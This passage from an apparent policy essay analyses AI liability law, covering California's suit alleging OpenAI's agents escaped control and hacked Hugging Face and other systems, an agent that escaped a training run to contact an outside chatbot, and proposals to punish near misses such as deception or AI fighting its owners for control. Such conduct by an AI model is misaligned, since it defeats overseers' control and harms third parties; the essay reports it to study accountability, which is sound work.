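Testing hundreds of hacking agents with reduced safeguards is uncommon. But this doctrine is in tension with Hugging Face's negligence claim against OpenAI, which would rest on the argument that ordinary precautions could have made the test safe. The more convincing that argument is, the less the test resembles blasting. A claimant can plead both and let the court choose. *Garcia* offers little guidance because it concerned a consumer app, so the strict liability proposals in the next section would probably need either legislation or a willing court.

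### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants whom the state may name later. Neither claim is for negligence, and the state isn't seeking compensation for Hugging Face.

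One claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. To prove that OpenAI misled the public, the state will compare what the company said publicly with what it knew. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks.

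The other claim is for public nuisance, an activity that harms a community or a considerable number of people. States have used it against polluters and, more recently, manufacturers. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a ruling requiring three companies to pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid award against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not extend to making and selling a lawful product. California's case against OpenAI differs from both because the alleged nuisance is the testing, and OpenAI sold nothing to the companies its agents attacked.

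OpenAI could reply that the agents harmed one company and a few other organisations, not a community. The state argues that everyone who uses the internet is at risk and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. In a later incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The state alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. If the state proves this, it will have evidence of a continuing danger, which a court needs to justify an order about future conduct.

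The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance, return money it acquired through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which California courts decide case by case. The following figures are illustrations for the two named defendants, not estimates of what the state will seek.

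| What counts as one violation | Number | Total penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | 17,600 | $88 million |

A court could also count a misleading statement once for each person who saw it, which might make the total much larger. If it doesn't, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring of agents, and that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that the public might learn little if the case settles before trial.

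OpenAI denies stonewalling the investigation and says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory faces. No court had ruled on the claims when the filing was reported.

The reliance on OpenAI's own reports supports one of Ramakrishnan's main criticisms of liability. If a developer expects lawyers to use its internal findings against it, it has less reason to look for dangers or write them down. Discovery can reveal what a company recorded, but not the results of tests it avoided running. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating their risks properly.

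### Suits by people the agents did not attack

LASST had already sued on 29 September, alleging that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law. The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

LASST was not a victim of the attack, so it must show that it has a right to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property. LASST says it diverted resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, but required that the work be separate from the lawsuit. OpenAI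 can argue that LASST would have been explaining AI risks anyway.

LASST must also show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the anti-hacking law requires. The ban on blaming an autonomous AI doesn't prove that anyone at the company knew the agents were entering Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues raise a similar question about the federal anti-hacking statute, which was written for human hackers. A negligence claim avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowledge.

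Florida is seeking a broader order. Its attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the safety of ChatGPT, pleading negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among other claims (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). After the break-ins, the attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Granting it would in effect create a licensing system for one company, and the judge would have to decide who could approve the safeguards and by what standard.

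### Section 230, the First Amendment and the chatbot cases

Developers have two defences based on speech. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Many lawyers doubt that it covers chatbots, because a chatbot composes its own sentences. The developer's best argument is that the chatbot's answer only repeats or summarises someone else's website. Section 230 wouldn't help against a claim by Hugging Face, which would be about what the agents did to its servers.

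The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits liability for speech. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the amendment protected the chatbot's words because users have a right to receive them. The judge declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage and let most of the claims continue. She later refused to allow an immediate appeal.

That decision was on a motion to dismiss, so the judge assumed that the facts in the complaint were true and did not decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death or whether the app was defective. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide either question and no appeals court will review the ruling. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

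*Raine v. OpenAI* could test the same issues. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT gave him explicit instructions on suicide (860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*). OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes similar product liability claims in *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, about a 23-year-old user. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users before California's November suit (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The number of complaints shows that claimants and their lawyers think these theories can succeed, but it isn't evidence that the allegations are true.

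Defamation law applies when an AI system makes a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company alleges that it lost customers because Google's AI search summary falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Google's summary drew on other websites, so the case could show how far Section 230 protects a company whose AI system combines other people's material into a new, false claim.

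A Georgia court decided a defamation case against OpenAI in May 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial because the journalist had not believed the answer, ChatGPT had warned him that it could make mistakes, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. Wolf River has a stronger claim of loss if it can show that customers cancelled contracts because of the summary.

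The largest settlement so far was over copyright. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging AI Legal Risks July 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, for acquiring pirated copies. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that Anthropic could still owe damages for keeping the pirated copies, and he had let authors and publishers sue as a group. Copyright law sets damages for each work, so they didn't have to prove how much money each copy had cost them. Someone injured by a chatbot has neither advantage and must usually prove their own loss and what caused it.

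### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has settled several questions in legislation that US courts are still deciding. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use online. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its later updates or by failing to supply a necessary security update.

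Much of the directive is about evidence. Suppose an AI health app tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine, and she becomes ill. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant test results, while protecting its trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume the app was defective. It must also presume a defect if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that sort of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

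Even with the documents, the patient might not be able to explain how the model produced its answer. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to her illness, was likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can challenge every presumption, so it could still win by showing that she had entered the wrong medicine.

The directive does not cover many of the losses a frontier model might cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. Property and data used only for work are excluded. Hugging Face could not use the directive, because it is a company and the model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model. Developers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge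 available at the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for frontier AI, whose failures often surprise its developers.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including some that the product rules exclude. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it was withdrawing the proposal because it expected no agreement. A European company in Hugging Face's position must therefore rely on its own country's negligence law.

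### Bills to widen or limit liability

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. It would also stop developers from using their terms of service to waive users' rights. The two hacking bills mentioned earlier are narrower and fit Hugging Face's situation more closely.

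Supporters of the AI LEAD Act argue that AI companies should face the same liability as carmakers, and that families shouldn't have to spend years arguing over whether a chatbot is a product. Opponents fear that lawsuits will slow useful development and ruin small companies. Ramakrishnan's work suggests a different objection, that product liability focuses on consumers and may miss accidents inside the laboratory. A law that classified AI as a product would do little about such accidents unless it also covered models that developers use only internally.

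Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would limit liability instead. When a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional used an AI system to serve a client, the client could not sue the developer over the system's errors if the developer had published specified information about its design and limits. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. Lummis argues that professionals already have a duty to check their tools and that the bill would give them the information to do so. But a developer could disclose a weakness without fixing it. If an AI system missed 2 percent of tumours and its developer disclosed this, a patient could sue only the doctor, who cannot retrain the model. Liability shields that depend on an outside inspection, which a later section covers, would at least require someone to check the developer's claims.

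Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. RAND gives legislators a reason to act either way, because uncertainty about liability may make some developers too cautious while others ignore the risk. But general software liability bills have mostly failed in the United States, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes, so the courts may settle many of these questions before Congress does.

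## Strict liability and punitive damages for catastrophic risk

Compensatory damages deter a developer only from causing harm it could later be made to pay for. If an AI system helped to kill a million people, damages at $10 million a life would come to $10 trillion, which would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any insurance policy. A worse disaster might leave no working courts, or no one alive to bring a claim.

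On AXRP, Weil gave the example of a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. Its expected profit is $50 billion. With 8 billion lives valued at $10 million each, the expected harm is $80 billion, so society should refuse the bet. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its owners' expected loss is only $1 million, so they may well accept it.

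*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Developers would first need to be strictly liable, so that victims could win without proving carelessness. Courts would then add punitive damages in these "near miss" cases.

### Strict liability for dangerous capabilities

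Weil proposes that courts treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and make developers pay for foreseeable harm arising from its dangerous nature. He thinks negligence is too narrow. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether she needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all, even though that decision may matter more than any test for the most dangerous models.

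Strict liability gives developers an incentive to take precautions that prevent accidents, because they pay less when fewer people are hurt. TechNet (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objects that the rule removes the incentive to invest in safety, but that is wrong for these precautions. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) makes the stronger objection that strict liability could raise the cost of insuring against injury and so harm the people it is supposed to protect.

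### The near-miss formula

In his drug trial example, Weil supposes that the AI system deceives 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that catastrophe was $2 billion, so Weil would give each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

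Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for the punitive damages *S* that one claimant receives:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

*N* is the unpayable harm the developer should have expected when it trained or released the system, meaning the probability of each catastrophe multiplied by its size. *CP* is the claimant's own compensatory damages, and *CT* is all payable harm the developer should have expected. *EP*, the elasticity, measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury also reduce the unpayable risk. For a precaution that halves the expected injury, *EP* is 1 if it also halves the unpayable risk and 0.2 if it reduces that risk by only 10 percent. *EA* is the average elasticity for all payable harms.

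Suppose a release has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected unpayable harm is $500 million. It also has a 10 percent chance of leading to a successful near-miss suit over a $10 million injury, so the expected payable harm is $1 million and *CP / CT* is 10. If this is the only kind of payable harm, *EP / EA* is 1 and the award is $5 billion. A 10 percent chance of paying $5 billion costs the developer $500 million on average, which equals the expected unpayable harm.

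This answer is correct only if *CT* is the expected harm. Weil defines it that way but suggests that a jury can estimate it from the harm the system actually did. In this example, that estimate would make *CT* $10 million and the award only $500 million. The developer would expect to pay $50 million, a tenth of the risk. His drug trial calculation has the same weakness, because $2 billion is enough only if the developer was certain to face the suit.

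The elasticity weight puts more of the penalty on accidents that resemble the feared catastrophe. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of deceiving someone and a separate 10 percent chance of losing someone's files, with a $5 million loss in each case. The elasticity is 1 for deception and 0.2 for lost files, so the average is 0.6. The award is about $4.2 billion for deception and $830 million for lost files. The developer still expects to pay $500 million in total, but it has much more reason to prevent deception.

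### When the jury gets the risk wrong

The table uses the earlier example of a single $10 million injury to show what happens if the jury misjudges the unpayable risk. The last column assumes that the jury would recognise a precaution that halved the risk, that the chance of a suit would stay at 10 percent, and that the developer could pay any award.

| Jury's estimate of the unpayable risk | Award | Developer's expected payment | Most it would spend to halve the risk |
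|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $50 million (ten times too low) | $500 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| $500 million (correct) | $5 billion | $500 million | $250 million |
| $5 billion (ten times too high) | $50 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |

An estimate that is too low leads a developer to skip useful precautions, while one that is too high can make it overspend or abandon a valuable product. A high estimate can also make a developer spend too little on precautions if it can't pay the award. If a company has $20 billion in assets, a precaution that halves the risk might lower the award from $50 billion to $25 billion, but either award would take everything the company owns, so it gains nothing from the precaution.

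Weil is willing to tolerate errors in both directions, but they don't cancel out here. If juries estimated the risk at ten times its true value half the time and a tenth of its true value the other half, the average estimate would be about $2.5 billion, five times the true value.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts' estimates to be improvised and vary widely. He also thinks developers would learn little from such awards about which risks to reduce, so they might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

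Weil proposes building the estimate from tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, experts would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would take it. If those chances are 5 percent and 1 percent, and the harm would be $1 trillion, the route adds $500 million to *N*. The total is a minimum, because experts may overlook some routes. The 1 percent figure is the hardest to defend, since a model that behaves well in a test may not do so elsewhere.

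Weil also wants the jury to avoid hindsight and estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have before the system's release. An accident suggests that the system was more dangerous than its developer thought, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. The jury would ignore both effects, but it could still treat the way the system failed as evidence of what the developer should have known.

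Trout would instead charge developers a fee for each training run. The government would survey experts, including the developers, about the chance of particular disasters, and pay more for answers that were more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty if most other respondents are honest too. Developers would pay the fee even if no near miss occurred. But the experts would have to estimate the risk before anything had gone wrong, and Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

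### Hanson's fixed formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar scheme in his blog post *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many AI safety researchers, so he wanted a policy that would help if the danger were real and cost little if it were not. He reasoned that so specific a disaster should have many near misses, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. Developers would be strictly liable for harm in such cases and would owe:

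*D = (M + H) × F^N*

*H* is the victims' loss. The government chooses *M*, an amount above zero, and *F*, a multiplier above one. Here *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had negligent monitors, changed greatly in its values, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole from someone else.

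Suppose *M* and *H* are $10 million each and *F* is 2. An agent that deceives people while its owner neglects to monitor it meets three conditions, so the owner owes $160 million. If all eight conditions apply, the owner owes $5.12 billion. Raising *F* to 3 would increase those amounts to $540 million and about $131 billion.

The jury no longer has to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which was Hanson's aim. But the government has to choose *F*, and a small change in *F* enormously changes the damages in the worst cases. Weil told AXRP that the formula seemed arbitrary, because it gives every condition equal weight and many of them, such as self-improvement, are matters of degree. He would welcome a simpler formula that approximated his own, but doesn't think anyone has the technical knowledge to write it yet.

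### The older theory of punitive damages

Both proposals build on an older economic argument. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the person who caused the harm had a significant chance of escaping liability. If victims successfully sue only one time in four, total damages should be four times the harm. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls this the "multiplier principle", but finds that the ideal amount is lower than this multiple under some systems of penalties and may be higher or lower under others.

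Weil extends the principle from cases where victims don't sue to catastrophes after which nobody could sue. This makes damages much harder to calculate. If victims of a $10 million accident win one time in ten, Polinsky and Shavell's theory sets total damages at $100 million, and the jury can at least measure the $10 million. Under Weil's proposal, the jury also has to estimate the harm from a disaster that never happened.

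Polinsky and Shavell doubt that punitive damages punish companies effectively, because shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the employees at fault. This objection matters less to Weil, who wants punitive damages to deter companies. Deterrence still requires managers to care about a large loss that might come years later.

### Missing warning shots

Suppose a developer trains its agents to avoid minor, visible deceptions, which cuts the chance of a near-miss suit from 10 percent to 5 percent without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Under Weil's formula, *CT* also halves and the award doubles to $10 billion. The developer still expects to pay $500 million, so it gains nothing by preventing only the small accidents.

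This defence works only if the jury recognises that the developer suppressed near misses and the developer can pay the larger award. If suppression cut the chance of a suit to 1 percent, the award would have to be $50 billion. But a developer with $20 billion in assets would have an expected loss of at most $200 million. If it eliminated near misses, it would pay nothing. Everyone else would also lose the warnings that small accidents provide.

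Some catastrophes may give no warning, even if nobody suppresses warning signs, and this limits how much harm Weil's scheme can cover. Weil estimates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, or $10 trillion if that amount is $10 billion. If there are only ten near misses, the limit falls to $100 billion. Weil suggests that if near misses prove rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with medicines.

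He expects some near misses to come from failed attempts to seize control and from systems too short-sighted to hide their aims. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents partly support this, but they don't show that an agent capable of causing a catastrophe would reveal itself first. Punitive damages also require someone to sue after a near miss, and Hugging Face indicated that it would not. The prospect of billions of dollars might have changed its mind, but it might also tempt people to provoke accidents. Weil would divert part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would reduce that temptation, and Hanson would also spread some of the money more widely.

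### Constitutional limits on the award

The US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected a $145 million punitive award on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be acceptable. The $5 billion award in the worked example is 500 times the compensation. At nine times the compensation, it would fall to $90 million, and the developer would expect to pay $9 million for creating a $500 million risk.

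The Court has sometimes allowed more. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages although the victim had lost only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. Weil's proposal also relies on harm that could have happened. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the potential harm that counts is harm to the claimant, and it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Almost everyone an AI catastrophe would hurt would be outside the case, so this rule may be a greater obstacle to Weil's proposal than the ratio.

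The litigation over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows how far courts may reduce an award. FindLaw records that the jury awarded some of the claimants $287 million in compensation and set punitive damages against Exxon at $5 billion, which an appeals court halved. In 2008, the Supreme Court limited punitive damages in maritime cases to the amount of compensation. The ruling rested on maritime law, not the Constitution, but it could influence other cases. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, argue that the one-to-one limit has no sound scientific basis, because the Court derived it from the median ratio in past verdicts.

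Calandrillo's *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (2010) argues more broadly against ratio limits, saying that awards should depend on the chance of escaping liability and not on how outrageous the conduct was. The economics is good, but the Supreme Court would have to abandon its own precedents to adopt this approach. Weil thinks a statute could meet the Court's concern about fair notice by specifying in advance how juries will calculate damages. Such a statute might not satisfy the Court's limits on the ratio or on punishing harm to people outside the case. A legislature could instead create a penalty payable to the state, but that would be subject to the Constitution's separate ban on excessive fines.

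### Open-weight models and small firms

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download and modify it. TechNet argues that strict liability would discourage such releases by making developers pay for uses they neither know about nor control. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) makes a similar point about companies that build products from other developers' models.

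Weil thinks courts could plausibly hold the original developer liable even when someone else has modified the model. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers after a near miss but can't recall published weights, which is a reason for caution before release. The same accident may therefore justify a larger award against an open-weight developer. Liability can't cover every effect of a release, though. If published weights help competitors catch up and a leading laboratory then rushes out a dangerous model, people harmed by that model couldn't realistically sue the company that published the weights.

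A start-up with $50 million in assets would lose no more than that to a $5 billion award, so punitive damages can't deter it properly unless it also has to carry insurance. Several companies may share responsibility for an accident, for instance if one trained the model, another adapted it and a third sold it. In many states the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, and would choose the richest.

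### What courts can change and what needs a statute

| Change | Could a court make it? | What legislation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous | Yes, and Weil is mildly optimistic | Certainty before the first accident |
| Interpret foreseeability broadly | Yes, case by case | One test for all cases |
| Award punitive damages without malice or recklessness | Yes, but Weil considers it unlikely | A rule confined to AI |
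| Base the award on a catastrophe that did not happen | Yes, within constitutional limits | Fair notice and a method of calculation |
| Count the value of a life to the person who died | Very unlikely | A change to wrongful-death law |
| Make juries follow a fixed formula | Very unlikely | A binding formula |

The third and largest change Weil's scheme requires is to allow punitive damages against a developer that was not even negligent. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. Courts have also not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's theory. Weil suspects that many judges see punitive damages as an expression of society's disapproval, which makes them hard to justify against a careful defendant.

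In almost every state, relatives can claim for their own losses when someone dies, but nobody can claim for the value of the life to the person who died. The change to wrongful-death law corrects this. Applied literally, the existing rule would put the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. Weil doubts that any court would go that far, but the rule could still lead juries to undervalue risks to life.

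A proposed Rhode Island House bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would make a version of the first change by holding developers strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive modifications of those models. These thresholds would exempt most small firms. The claimant must show that the model did something that would be negligence, another civil wrong or a crime if a human did it. The developer can avoid strict liability by proving that the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. The bill does not address punitive damages.

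Strict liability would apply only if the model's user neither intended the conduct nor could reasonably have anticipated it. This condition could exclude accidents like the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was itself the user of the models, so the more foreseeable the attack was, the weaker the strict liability claim would be. If that claim failed, the victim would have to sue for negligence.

A Senate committee recommended holding the companion bill for further study in March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). Supporters introduced a new House version in February 2026 (LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026)). TechNet opposed it. Weil told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue and that some state legislators fear the technology lobby. He is more hopeful about a time when politicians are seriously considering a ban or pause on AI development, because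 making companies pay for harm would then look like the moderate choice.

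## Requiring developers to carry insurance or prove they can pay

A financial security requirement is a legal duty to hold insurance, a bond or reserves large enough to pay for harm up to a set amount. Drivers, oil tanker owners and nuclear plant operators all have this duty. Extending it to frontier developers would help victims collect what a court awards them. It could also give a company that can't pay for a disaster more reason to prevent one, depending on the amount required and how the insurer sets the premium.

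### How much cover changes a decision

The $40 million safeguard described earlier cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident from 0.3 percent to 0.1 percent. A developer that could pay the full $50 billion would save $100 million a year in expected damages by buying it, but one that could lose at most $10 billion would save only $20 million, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard.

Suppose the law makes this second developer buy insurance and limits its liability to the amount of cover required. The insurer charges a premium equal to the expected cost of claims.

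| Required cover | Yearly premium without safeguard | Yearly premium with safeguard | Saving | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| $10 billion | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| $20 billion | $60 million | $20 million | $40 million | Breaks even |
| $30 billion | $90 million | $30 million | $60 million | Yes |
| $50 billion | $150 million | $50 million | $100 million | Yes |
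| $50 billion, but the insurer ignores the safeguard | $150 million | $150 million | $0 | No |

If the insurer lowers the premium to reflect the full reduction in risk, the safeguard pays for itself once the required cover reaches $20 billion. With half that discount, the cover would have to reach $40 billion. With no discount, the developer has less financial incentive to be careful than it would without insurance, when it would gain $20 million a year from being careful.

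A smaller policy is enough if the developer's own assets are also at risk. For example, $10 billion of the developer's money and $10 billion of insurance put a total of $20 billion at stake. According to Trout, Weil would have the insurance pay only after the developer has exhausted its assets, which keeps moral hazard low.

There is good evidence from other industries that companies behave this way. The economist Judson Boomhower found that when Texas made oil and gas producers post bonds, about 6 percent of them left the business, mostly small companies with poor environmental records, and environmental outcomes improved. The largest producers' output didn't change. Trout cites Boomhower's study as evidence that a mandate can reduce harm, but the study also suggests that a mandate matters least to companies that could already pay.

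### Whether the largest developers can already pay

In a December 2025 article, Trout examined whether frontier developers could pay a sudden $20 billion liability. He chose that amount because he estimates it is the most commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could pay, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. It was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, because they might have had to raise more money from investors just after a disaster.

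He concluded that inability to pay is not the main reason to require insurance. This surprised him, because he had earlier argued that it was. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times.

His figures for the start-ups, including a value of about $60 billion and annualised revenue of about $2 billion for Anthropic, are now out of date. Anthropic's prospectus for its initial public offering, filed on 26 October 2026, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the company's expected value above $1 trillion, so a $20 billion liability would be about 2 percent of it. But Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, which includes changes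 in the value of financial instruments. A high share price is also poor security, because the accident that created the liability would reduce the value of any shares the company sold to pay for it.

The answer also depends heavily on the $20 billion figure, which is based on what insurers might cover, not on how much harm an accident might do. Many more companies couldn't pay for a $50 billion accident, and none could pay for the trillion-dollar catastrophes that the punitive damages Weil proposes are meant to deter. A rich company can also put its AI work in a subsidiary with few assets, so a rule would need to make the parent guarantee the subsidiary's debts.

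The main reason to require insurance from the richest developers is what insurers do before an accident. Letting these companies show a healthy balance sheet instead would protect victims but probably wouldn't change how the companies behave.

### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers lose money when their customers cause harm, so they have reason to inspect companies, adjust premiums, make particular safeguards a condition of cover, and pay for safety research.

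Trout, Dattani and Kvist offer several precedents in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance company in Philadelphia in 1752 that encouraged people to build in brick. Insurers later funded Underwriters' Laboratories, which tests and certifies electrical products, and in 1959 they set up an institute that developed crash ratings for cars. Trout, Dattani and Kvist mention no failures, and all three have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards and audits for AI insurance.

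Trout's longer article does examine the failures, and it sets out when insurance makes an industry safer. It can do so only if something is distorting companies' decisions that an insurer could correct. Besides the commercial race and the easily copied safety research described earlier, he identifies two such distortions in AI. Founders are overconfident, and developers share a reputation, so one company's disaster could turn the public against all of them. He sees little need to require insurance for everyday faults, because customers already push developers to fix them.

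The insurer must then have a reason to work on safety. Insurers told Trout that they give disproportionate attention to policies above roughly $100 million. A specialised insurer knows its industry better than a general one, and an insurer without competitors gains more from its own safety research. Trout finds that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, insurers owned by their customers.

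Liability law also affects how insurers reduce their losses. An insurer can do this by preventing accidents or by helping its customer defeat victims' claims, and the second is often cheaper if victims have to prove negligence. An insurer that covered every developer might prefer low safety standards, because courts compare a company's precautions with those of its competitors. Trout therefore thinks insurance works best alongside clear, strict liability.

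His evidence on pollution fits this account. Insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm. But the evidence from cyber insurance is mixed. Riedenstein says in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (2025) that insurers' worries about hacking helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff showing that cyber insurers also hired lawyers who hid damaging information about their customers' security.

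Insurers can sometimes estimate a rare risk well with little accident data. A 1981 study calculated from nuclear insurance premiums that insurers expected one serious accident every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A report for the US government had estimated one every 20,000 reactor-years. A later study of actual incidents showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

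Insurers do much worse with risks they haven't thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies for no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. An AI insurer could probably learn to price a familiar accident, such as an agent breaking out of a test, but it would be no better than anyone else at pricing a kind of accident that nobody had imagined.

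### What developers can buy in late 2026

Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article from October 2026, reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. The $20 billion in the safeguard example is 400 times Munich Re's limit and about 67 times OpenAI's reported cover.

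George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". If he is right, developers' reluctance to buy insurance is a smaller problem than Trout assumed, and a mandate would mainly have to create supply. As an insurer, though, he has a reason to describe demand as strong.

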